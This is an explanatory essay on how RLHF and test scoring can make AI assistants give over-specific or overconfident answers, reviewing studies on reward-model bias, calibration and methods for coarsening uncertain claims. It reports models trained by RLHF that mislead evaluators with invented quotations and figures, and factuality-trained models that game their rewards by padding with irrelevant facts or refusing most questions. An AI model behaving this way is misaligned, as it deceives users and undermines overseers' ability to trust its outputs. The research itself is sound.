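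## Does training on these labels make assistants too specific?

Even a small bias in the labels can grow in training. Suppose, for illustration, that 54% of labels favour a precise answer over a coarse one that differs in nothing else. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its reward is then higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.54}{0.46} \approx 0.16$$

The optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of a precise answer by $e^{0.16/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

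| $\tau$ | Odds multiplied by | Precise answers after training, if 10% before | If 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 12% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 36% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 73% | 96% |

Only one result in the table matches the raters' 54%, and it requires both $\tau = 1$ and a model that gives precise answers half the time before training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that at $\tau = 1$ any other starting point pulls the result towards the model's earlier behaviour. A model that gave precise answers 10% of the time ends up giving them 12% of the time, and one that never gave them would still not give any after training.

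The same arithmetic applies whether the preference is justified or mistaken. If 54% of labels favoured the coarse answer instead, training would make the assistant coarser by the same factors.

### When the calculation fails

The table assumes that every precise answer has the same lead over every coarse one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what happens when rewards vary. They were studying assistants that agree with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any feature that a response either has or lacks. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers to a question are precise, training changes that share by

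$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the precise answers, $m_0$ is the same average over the coarse ones, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model nearly always answers in one way, so a bias in the labels makes the most difference where the model wavers.

Because $e^{r/\tau}$ grows so fast, the highest-scoring answers dominate these averages. Suppose 90% of the precise answers an assistant might give look plausible and beat the coarse answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% are obviously wrong and win 2% of the time. Precise answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. If every precise answer won 54% of the time, training at $\tau = 0.1$ would raise their odds fivefold. Here it raises them 52-fold, because it drops the obviously wrong answers and multiplies the plausible ones, whether or not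 they are true. With an extremely high $\tau$, the same labels would make precise answers slightly rarer, because the obviously wrong ones pull their average reward just below that of the coarse answer.

The average can also mislead in the other direction. If raters favour the precise answer 64% of the time on half of all questions and 44% of the time on the other half, the overall figure is again 54%. From an even start with $\tau = 0.1$, the assistant would give precise answers to nearly all of the first kind of question and 8% of the second. Its overall share would be 54%, matching the labels, even though it had become far more predictable on each question.

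Real training also stops well short of the ideal solution. One experiment described below set the penalty $\tau$ to 0.01. At that value, the ideal solution would multiply the odds by about nine million for a gap of 0.16. The effect of $\tau$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving $\tau$.

Some developers instead use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers from an assistant. In that case, the size of the gap may not matter. If half of the answers are precise and each of them scores slightly higher than every coarse one, the best of four will be precise 94% of the time. In practice, other differences between answers would often outweigh such a small gap.

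Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap between two kinds of response predicts which kind becomes more common. For questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. The same procedure would work for specificity, using 64 responses that give an exact date and 64 that give only the year.

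### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) traced a bias from reward models to the assistants trained on them. They studied the confidence ratings, from 0 to 10, that a model gives after its answer. Like a hedge, such a rating doesn't change how specific the answer is.

The researchers tested the reward models by adding a random rating, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to responses from RewardBench. When two responses were otherwise identical, the models consistently preferred the one with the high rating. That is sensible for good responses, but the models did the same for bad ones. When a good response had a low rating and a bad one had a high rating, the models chose the bad response much more often than without ratings. The bias was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a rating.

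Raters probably did not teach the reward models this directly, because the training data rarely contains confidence ratings, as Leng and colleagues note. The models may have extended a preference for confident wording to numerical ratings.

The researchers also compared two small models, Llama 3 8B and Tülu 2 7B, before and after preference training. The models spread their ratings over much of the scale before training, but gave mostly ratings near the top afterwards. This happened whether developers had used a separate reward model or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs without one.

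Leng and colleagues then tried two changes to training. One retrains the reward model on responses with ratings attached. For a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $j$, each with a high rating $h$ and a low rating $l$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(c,h)-r(c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(j,l)-r(j,h)\big)$$

so that a high rating raises the score of a good response and lowers that of a bad one.

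The other change keeps the reward model as it is but hides the rating from it. The training program takes the resulting score $\hat r$, compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores, and computes

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $s$ is the rating divided by 10. If a response scores one point above average, a rating of 10 adds a point and a rating of 0 takes one off. For a response one point below average, the effects are reversed. Since the adjustment changes in a straight line with $s$, an assistant that exploited it perfectly would only ever say 0 or 10.

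The table gives the calibration error for Llama 3 8B when it answered without first reasoning, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In the third column of figures, some training prompts included a request for a rating, but the reward model was still the original, biased one.

| Questions | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with rating prompts | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
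|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science exams | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

In this table, calibration error fell on four of the six sets after ordinary RLHF, although Leng and colleagues write that RLHF worsened calibration. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on those four, which shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model is as confident as before. Assuming the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose on every set, but by less than two percentage points.

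The rating prompts had a much larger effect. On the maths questions, the model was wrong 89.5% of the time and its calibration error was also 89.5 points, as we would expect if it answered "10" every time. The two figures also match for counting objects, at 49.7. The reward model's bias had little influence on the assistant's ratings until those ratings could earn reward in training. The bias then pushed them to the top of the scale.

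Both changes to training lowered the error on all six sets compared with ordinary RLHF, for Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, but mainly by making the models less confident in all their answers, right or wrong. For Llama 3, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, averaged 55% after ordinary RLHF, 56% with the retrained reward model and 54% with the adjusted reward. Guessing would give 50%. An assistant has to know which of its answers are doubtful to choose between "1958" and a full date, and these models had hardly improved at that.

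A version for DPO did better. When Mistral 7B reasoned through the maths questions, its calibration error fell from 41.8 to 18.9 points, and the chance that a right answer was rated higher than a wrong one rose from 53% to 72%.

The changes had little effect on general quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Llama 3 scored 8.00 after ordinary RLHF, 8.05 with the retrained reward model and 7.87 with the adjusted reward. Neither method checks whether an answer is true. If the reward model gives "22 March 1958" a high score, the adjusted reward will encourage the assistant to express confidence in it.

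### Training on what raters fail to notice

Assistants rarely give confidence ratings in ordinary conversation, but they can also become more convincing through what they say. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the work of small models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could consult the passage and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

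They trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments on the same kind of task, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

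| Training reward | Rise in share of work evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong work they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers was worse than chance. They didn't put in less effort after RLHF, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs.

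Exact figures can make a wrong answer more convincing, as in one question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong option with general remarks about publishers' income. After RLHF, it defended the same option with an invented quotation about open access adding $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. An evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

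The model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but less convincingly. Wen and colleagues also found that after RLHF its arguments were more consistent and its programs harder to read, so false detail was only one of several ways its work became more persuasive. They did not measure whether the answers became more precise overall.

When the researchers ran a control that trained models on whether answers were actually correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This shows that the reward was at fault, not reinforcement learning itself. Raters who don't have time to check a date may similarly teach an assistant to invent dates that look right.

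### Habits from pretraining

A model may tend to give precise answers before any rater has judged its output, as Srinivas and colleagues found with the Pythia models. Biographies usually give a full date of birth, so a model that imitates them will tend to produce a full date, whether or not it has learned the correct one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a model will often be wrong, even if every statement in its training text is true. The paper shows that a model's probabilities can be used to classify statements as valid or invalid. A model that cannot do this reliably must also produce invalid statements, at a rate at least roughly twice its misclassification rate. Birthdays are especially hard because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about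 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. It also assumes the form of the answer. If the training text gave only the year for little-known people, a model could imitate it by answering "1958". The theory therefore explains false dates, but the tendency to give a full date rather than a year must come from the text or from later training.

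### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors persist because of how language models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for abstaining, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" could still score below a fair response containing invented facts.

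"Why Language Models Hallucinate" extends its argument about guessing to how specific an answer is, giving "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn" as an example of an overconfident bluff. If a test accepts only Bils's full date of birth, an assistant with a 30% chance of getting it right expects 0.3 points for the date and none for "1958". Even a random day in 1958 would have a higher expected score than the year alone.

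But this applies only to tests where a model could give a less specific answer. Many of the ten are multiple-choice, and one checks whether changes to software work. These can teach a model to guess "B" instead of abstaining, but they don't let it choose between giving a date and giving only a year. Short-answer trivia tests do, and they can teach it to give the more specific answer if the grader accepts nothing less exact.

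Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how confident it needs to be and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is $t$, a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 4 points at $t = 0.8$. With the usual chances of being right, 0.3 for the date and 0.9 for the year, the date has an expected score of $0.3 - 0.7\times4 = -2.5$ points and the year $0.9 - 0.1\times4 = 0.5$. So the model should give the year if the grader accepts it, and otherwise say "I don't know".

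A low test score changes a model only if developers act on it, either by choosing the version that scores best or by using the same grading as a verifiable reward in training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper of the same name, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again argue that both next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing.

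### Separating the causes

Pretraining and biased labels can both make an assistant too specific, and under the ideal solution their effects on the odds of a precise answer multiply. Suppose that a model gives precise answers 90% of the time before RLHF. With $\tau = 0.1$, labels that favour the precise answer 54% of the time would raise this to 98%. Unbiased labels would leave it at 90%, and labels that favour the coarse answer 54% of the time would lower it to 64%. An assistant that is too specific is therefore weak evidence that its raters were biased.

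To tell the causes apart, researchers have to compare versions of a model that differ in only one stage or one reward:

| Comparison | What changed | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, on real and invented people | nothing in training, which used only text | models can favour specific answers without any labels |
| GPT-3 models before and after RLHF | RLHF added | the loss of hedges came after pretraining |
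| Leng and colleagues, with rating prompts | the reward model | a biased reward model can cause overconfident ratings |
| Wen and colleagues' control | human-like reward or true correctness | a flawed reward makes errors more convincing |

Only the Pythia comparison concerns specificity, and it leaves out RLHF. The other results show that preference training can change how sure or convincing a model sounds. RLHF can also reduce errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it has made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions.

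A direct test would ask a model about events for which it knows the year but not the day. Researchers would record how often it gives a full date, then train separate copies using ordinary human labels, labels corrected for specificity, and grades from a program that accepts only exact answers. If the model already gave full dates before this training, pretraining would be the main cause. If the habit grew with ordinary labels but not with corrected ones, the raters would have caused the increase. The third copy would show how much exact-match grading can add to the habit.

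### Too much doubt and too little detail

Assistants can also be too general. Arena users voted against cautious, noncommittal responses, and training on those votes should make such responses rarer. But training with reward models that don't penalize vague overviews, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, could make an assistant more general. The same assistant might invent an exact birthday when asked a short question and give a shallow overview when asked a long one.

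Asking a model to be more careful can lead it to add doubt to a correct answer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, OLMo 2 13B, an open model, correctly named Woody Allen. When the prompt also asked it to express uncertainty, it gave the same name but added that it was uncertain whether he had shared the credit. That addition would make a reader less confident in a correct answer without giving a useful warning.

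Whether a model hedges too much depends on what we compare its wording with. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. An AI judge rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. They estimated the model's internal confidence in three ways: from its activations, from the probabilities of the words it chose, and from whether it wrote something consistent when it continued again from the same point.

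| QwQ-32B | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Internal confidence, three estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89, 0.80, 0.79 |
| Legal reasoning | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.77, 0.74, 0.81 |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.82, 0.61, 0.70 |

In all three cases, QwQ-32B sounded less sure than any estimate of its internal confidence, so by that standard it hedged too much. This was true even on the expert questions, where it was wrong 89% of the time and sounded far too sure for its accuracy. These ratings cover the reasoning, where a model may write "wait" or "maybe" while it checks its work, so the final answers may sound quite different.

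### Measurements of recent models

Eikema and colleagues compared how decisively models worded short final answers with how confident the models were. They asked each question repeatedly and treated a model as more confident in a claim when its other answers contradicted it less often. A score of 1 means the wording matches the confidence perfectly, and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on questions about little-known facts, and between 0.55 and 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

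When Eikema and colleagues trained the models on their own answers, with hedges added to match how consistent those answers were, the scores rose to between 0.71 and 0.79, so the earlier low scores do not mean that the information was missing. But when a model is very uncertain, an answer with an accurate hedge can still be a poor one. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the retrained OLMo model gave a name and added that he was unlikely to be the director. A less specific answer would have been more useful, if the model could have given one reliably.

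Reasoning models had similar difficulties. Gani and colleagues tested seven models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and found that training a model to reason did not by itself bring its wording closer to its internal confidence. Prompts that had helped other models mostly failed. The three estimates of confidence also disagreed considerably, so how faithful a model looked could depend on which one they used. Their average scores for QwQ-32B ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, but these can't be compared with Eikema's, because the formula covers only the range of confidence a model shows. A model that always sounded equally sure could still score well if its confidence hardly varied.

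Commercial models differ greatly in how often they guess. Live in the Future, a website that quotes the results second-hand, gives hallucination rates on a test called AA-Omniscience of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model can lower it by abstaining. Developers can evidently make very different choices about when a model should answer. Newer models are not always more cautious, since Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor.

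We can infer little about raters from these differences, because human labels are now only one of several influences on training. The measurements also don't cover grain size. Eikema's method gives a model the same score for answering "1958" with the right level of confidence, whether or not the model could also have given the day.

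## Can an assistant learn to choose the right level of detail?

An assistant that knows a year but not the day has to recognise what it doesn't know and adjust the precision of its answer. Srinivas and colleagues found that the Pythia models had the information for both steps. From a model's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell real names from invented ones and predict whether the model's next words would be specific or generic. But the models did not connect the two kinds of information. Most methods for connecting them rework the model's answers afterwards, while others change its training.

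### Combining several answers into one

Yona and colleagues tried the simplest approach on 12,452 questions, each with about three correct answers ranging from fine to coarse. A language model wrote the coarser answers using descriptions from the database Wikidata. The researchers checked the answers to 124 questions and found them all true, though about 6% were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

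Decoding with response aggregation samples several answers to one question and uses a language model to find what they have in common. For example, ChatGPT gave three dates for Mark Bils's birthday that share only the year, so the combined answer should be "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the method returns "I don't know".

The researchers marked the answers of two Google models, PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L, in two ways. One accepted only the finest answer, and the other accepted any correct level. For ordinary answers the second way gave scores only about 5 points higher, because the models rarely gave coarse answers. With aggregation the difference was nearly 20 points. This compares two ways of marking the same answers, so it isn't a 20-point improvement over ordinary answers. The breakdown for PaLM 2-M shows what aggregation changed:

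| How PaLM 2-M answered | Finest level, correct | Coarser, correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | about 45% | 5% | about 0% | 50% |
| With permission to say "I don't know" | about 39% | 5% | 20% | about 36% |
| Aggregation | about 37% | 20% | 7% | about 36% |

The first column is the remainder after subtracting the others. Aggregation removed as many errors as abstention did, and more often left the reader with a correct answer. But it also lowered the share of correct precise answers by about 8 points, presumably because the model's answers sometimes varied between samples even when it had the right one. On the GRANOLA score, which gives partial credit for coarser answers, aggregation beats ordinary answers only if a coarse answer earns more than about half the credit of a precise one.

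Aggregation helped most with obscure subjects. As subjects became less well known, accuracy at the finest level of detail fell steeply, while accuracy counting correct answers at any level of detail flattened out. Yona and colleagues suggest using the method as a reward in RLHF, to teach a model to match its level of detail to what it knows. They scored the answers against references and did not test whether people preferred them.

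### Coarsening one claim at a time

A biography can contain dozens of claims, and a model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose a method called Selective Abstraction that treats each claim separately:

1. The model writes a response and splits it into short claims, each with one piece of information.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim.
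3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and rates those too.
4. The program keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold.
5. The model joins the chosen versions into a readable text.

Suppose the threshold is 85% and the model assigns 30% confidence to "born on 1 December 1958", 40% to "born in December 1958" and 90% to "born in 1958". The program keeps only the year. At a threshold of 95%, it would have to use something vaguer, such as "born in the 1950s", or drop the claim.

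The researchers judge the result by its risk and by how much information it retains. Risk is the share of claims for which an automated search of Wikipedia finds no support. To measure the information in a claim, they ask how many things of the same kind it could be true of:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number that fit the claim})}{\log(\text{number of that kind})}$$

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. The retained information is the rewritten text's total score divided by the original's.

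A higher threshold lowers both risk and retained information. Goren and colleagues plotted risk against retained information and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information. Compared with deleting every claim below the threshold, Selective Abstraction reduced the area by an average of 20.68% for biographies and 13.24% for questions on other subjects across five models. The best result in the study was a 35.61% reduction, for GPT-5.2's biographies.

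A simpler version, in which the model revised each uncertain claim without writing a series of alternatives, did almost as well. The full method's area was only 7% to 8% smaller on average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the model make claims less specific. Combining five whole responses, as in Yona's method, worked much worse on long texts. At the same level of retained information, its risk was 16 points higher for biographies and 26 points higher for other subjects.

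Goren and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's knowledge and its confidence ratings. In one test with the open model gpt-oss-120b, a threshold of 80% reduced the share of unsupported claims only from 81% to 64%, and the average response took 281 seconds instead of 109.

High thresholds can also remove the useful content from a text. When a user asked why a friend had not replied for three days after a small argument, the original response suggested that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 75%, this became "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

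### Which version do readers prefer?

Goren and colleagues tested usefulness on 100 pairs, each with an original response and its coarser version. They used three runs of an AI judge, GPT-5.6 SOL, which played the role of the person who had asked the question. The judge was not told which version was which and could consult two web sources per pair.

| Model that wrote the response | Coarser version preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
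|---|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight models | 55 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| All | 58 | 21 | 21 |

GPT-5.2 also wrote the biographies that showed the 35.61% gain. Its responses had fewer errors to begin with, so a large relative gain could mean only a few corrections, while true claims lost detail too. In many of the pairs that the original won, the judge found the two versions about equally correct and preferred the more detailed one. Coarsening may therefore become less attractive as models improve, unless their confidence ratings improve too.

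The only human evidence is one person's judgments of 30 of these pairs, which matched the AI majority on 25. That is too little to show what people generally prefer. The judge could also look facts up and was told to weigh correctness. A rater who can't tell that "22 March 1958" is wrong might well prefer it to a version that gives only the year.

### Keeping, coarsening or deleting a claim

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, use a simpler method to control how specific each claim is. Their program can keep a claim, replace it with a single coarser version, or delete it. A supported claim earns 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form, and a deleted claim earns nothing. An unsupported claim loses 1 point at either level.

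A precise claim with probability $p$ of being supported is worth $2p-1$ on average, and a coarser claim with probability $q$ is worth $1.6q-1$. With the usual probabilities of 0.3 for Bils's full date and 0.9 for the year, the date is worth −0.4 and the year 0.44. The precise claim is the better choice whenever $p > 0.8q$ and its average value is above zero.

The researchers applied this to 11,705 claims GPT-5.4 made in response to 2,280 prompts. Their program estimated the support for each claim and set its thresholds using other prompts with known results.

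| Treatment of the claims | Claims left, in either form | Supported | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or delete | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or delete | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| The same, with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

Most of the gain came from deletion. Judging from the published totals, the program coarsened only about 260 claims and deleted 620. Even with perfect knowledge, it would have coarsened only about 250, because the coarser version was supported for only about 28% of the roughly 900 unsupported claims. Errors like the one in Mark Bils's birthday, where the year is right and only the day is wrong, may therefore be less common than they seem. But each claim had just one coarser version, and a longer series of versions like Goren's might have saved more claims from deletion.

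Unnecessary coarsening lowered the score. With fixed thresholds not adjusted to the data, the program coarsened about 2,100 claims and scored 0.852, hardly better than leaving the text unchanged. Huang and colleagues chose the values of 1, 0.6 and −1 themselves, and their results are based on evidence for the claims, not on readers' preferences.

### Teaching the model to do it

Editing every response takes time, so other researchers have tried to train the behaviour into a model. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced factuality-controlled generation, which lets the user set what share of the facts must be correct. To make training examples, they took biographies written by the small model Mistral 7B and removed the facts with the lowest model confidence until the rest met the target. They then trained the model on 3,302 examples with different targets and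 tested it on biographies of 183 new people.

| Required share of correct facts | Met without asking | Met when asked, before training | Met when asked, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Simply asking for accuracy did not help, but training did. Oddly, the last column shows that a user who needed 80% accuracy had a better chance of getting it by asking for 100%, because a biography with no errors also meets the lower targets. Even then, more than three quarters of the biographies failed.

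The training examples only delete facts. A model that followed them perfectly would leave out Bils's date of birth when unsure of the day, even if it was sure of the year. Gong and colleagues measure informativeness by counting facts, so their measure would not distinguish a full date from the year alone. They did not ask people to evaluate the results.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, trained a model to make claims less specific. They sampled 100 answers to each question and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. Starting with the most common answer, they gradually added the most similar alternatives and had a language model write a claim covering each larger set. They used questions with known answers to find how large a set had to be for a given level of accuracy. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the rewritten claims. They also trained one version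 on preference pairs in which the chosen claim was the one that fitted the required confidence. Preference training can therefore teach a model to adjust its level of detail, if the labels depend on something other than a rater's taste.

The trained model kept the founding date of the United States at every confidence level. For Miguel Díaz's birthday, it kept "May 8, 1994" at the lowest level, gave only the year at a higher one, and wrote "not a typical or common birthdate" at a still higher one. The students in Ackerman and Goldsmith's experiments often said "don't know" instead of giving such an uninformative answer. A model needs a similar limit on how coarse its answers can be, and an accuracy target alone doesn't set one. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the rewritten claims were true, but not whether people liked them.

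### When a factuality reward leads a model to say less

Rewarding accuracy alone creates the opposite risk, that the model will give too little detail. If the reward is the share of claims that are correct, one correct claim earns as much as fifty, and each further claim could lower the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) observed this loss of detail in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In the first stage of training, they had Llama 3.1 8B write ten responses to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest share of correct claims. The average share rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of correct claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

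For the next stage they designed a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + a\,\ln(1+F) + b\,J$$

$T$ is the number of claims that an automatic checker finds in a response, and $F$ is the number it finds support for. The first part is close to the share of claims that are correct, and the second rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the response to the original model's and 0 otherwise. $a$ and $b$ are the weights on detail and on the judge's opinion.

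The extra 1 in the first fraction's denominator already favours saying more. A single correct claim scores 0.5, and fifty correct claims score 0.98. Adding a claim raises this fraction on average if the claim's chance of being correct is higher than the current value of $F/(T+1)$.

The researchers trained the model with different combinations of the three parts and averaged the results over six test sets. A second judge, GPT-4o, compared the responses with the original model's.

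| Reward | Correct share | Correct claims per response | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, $a = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $a = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Without the judge in the reward, the model earned reward with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A reward for detail made this worse, and including the judge largely prevented it.

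This reward also counts correct claims without measuring how precise they are. If the checker treats each as one claim, "born in 1958" counts as much as "born on 1 December 1958", and the year is more likely to be right. Only the judge could favour the date. A model could therefore raise its score by making its claims less precise, and the number of correct claims would not reveal this.

Chen and colleagues say that their study lacks human validation because checking one long response costs about $4. The preference figures come from GPT-4o, which chose vague overviews more often than people did in Bharadwaj's experiments.

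In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five such training methods and found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model in a common test. One method, FAITH, reduced long answers to a sentence or a single word. Its biographies averaged 0.4 correct claims, against 12.0 for the untrained model, yet its share of correct claims was slightly higher (37.4% against 35.1%). Another method, KnowRL, produced a model that declined most questions on a trivia test, which raised its score because the score excluded refusals.

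Amatya and colleagues also reran Chen's method with a tenth of the training. Accuracy on biographies rose by about one point, and the number of correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. This run is too short to refute the original result. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies, which they attribute to the reward. But the other methods that produced long answers had at least as many, so the reward can't be the only cause.

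Two of the researchers tested the automatic fact-checker by labelling 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on such verdicts may also lose detail, because it learns to avoid some true claims for which the search found no evidence. Exact details about little-known people may be affected most.

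Some developers add human preferences back into the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factuality reward with a length penalty and a score from a preference reward model, which is there to keep the text readable. If that reward model favours exact dates, it will work against the factuality reward.

### Changing how raters label answers

A later round of preference training could undo any of the trained behaviours. In the earlier calculation, labels that favoured precise answers only 54% of the time could raise their share from 10% to 36%. A developer could avoid the problem by editing responses after training, as Goren and colleagues do, or by changing what the labels reward.

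One change is to show raters a fact-check result beside each response. In the example of Bils's birthday, raters chose the full date in 75% of pairs without checking and 35% with it. But an automatic check would have to be better than the one Amatya and colleagues tested. If a third of a check's rejections were wrong, raters would learn to distrust true details, and the labels could start to favour coarse answers too much.

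The form of the display also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with help from an AI model. When the display marked the model's uncertainty on individual words, their final answers matched the model's 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% when it showed no uncertainty. A single uncertainty rating for the whole response made no significant difference. These people were using the answers, not rating them, and they saw the model's uncertainty instead of a fact-check. Still, the result suggests that marking doubtful words can make people agree with a model more often.

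Raters could also score accuracy and informativeness separately, as Lin and colleagues had evaluators do for *TruthfulQA*. A preference pair records which answer won but not by how much, and fact-checks don't change that. Giving the date can therefore win most comparisons even when giving only the year is worth more on average, or the reverse. A reward model that learned to predict the scores would avoid both errors.

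A program could supply part of the informativeness score. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) trained one to measure how coarse a text is, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" a 29, the same sentence with "California" a 40, and with "the United States" a 55. Given two answers to the same question from Yona's collection, it ordered them correctly 89% of the time. It does not measure how much detail the reader needs or check whether a sentence is true, so raters or a fact-checker would still have to judge accuracy.

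The third change is to take points off for errors. The same penalty for every error already counts more heavily against precise answers, because they are wrong more often. With $\lambda = 1$, the date is worth 0.30 and the year 0.12 without a penalty, and a penalty of 0.3 is enough to put the year ahead. Penalising precise errors more than coarse ones is therefore unnecessary, and it could be a mistake, since the wrong century usually misleads a reader more than the wrong day.

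Too large a penalty makes "I don't know" the best reply. Even with $\lambda = 0.1$, which is generous to coarse answers, a penalty of 10 gives the year an average value of −0.26, although it has a 90% chance of being right.
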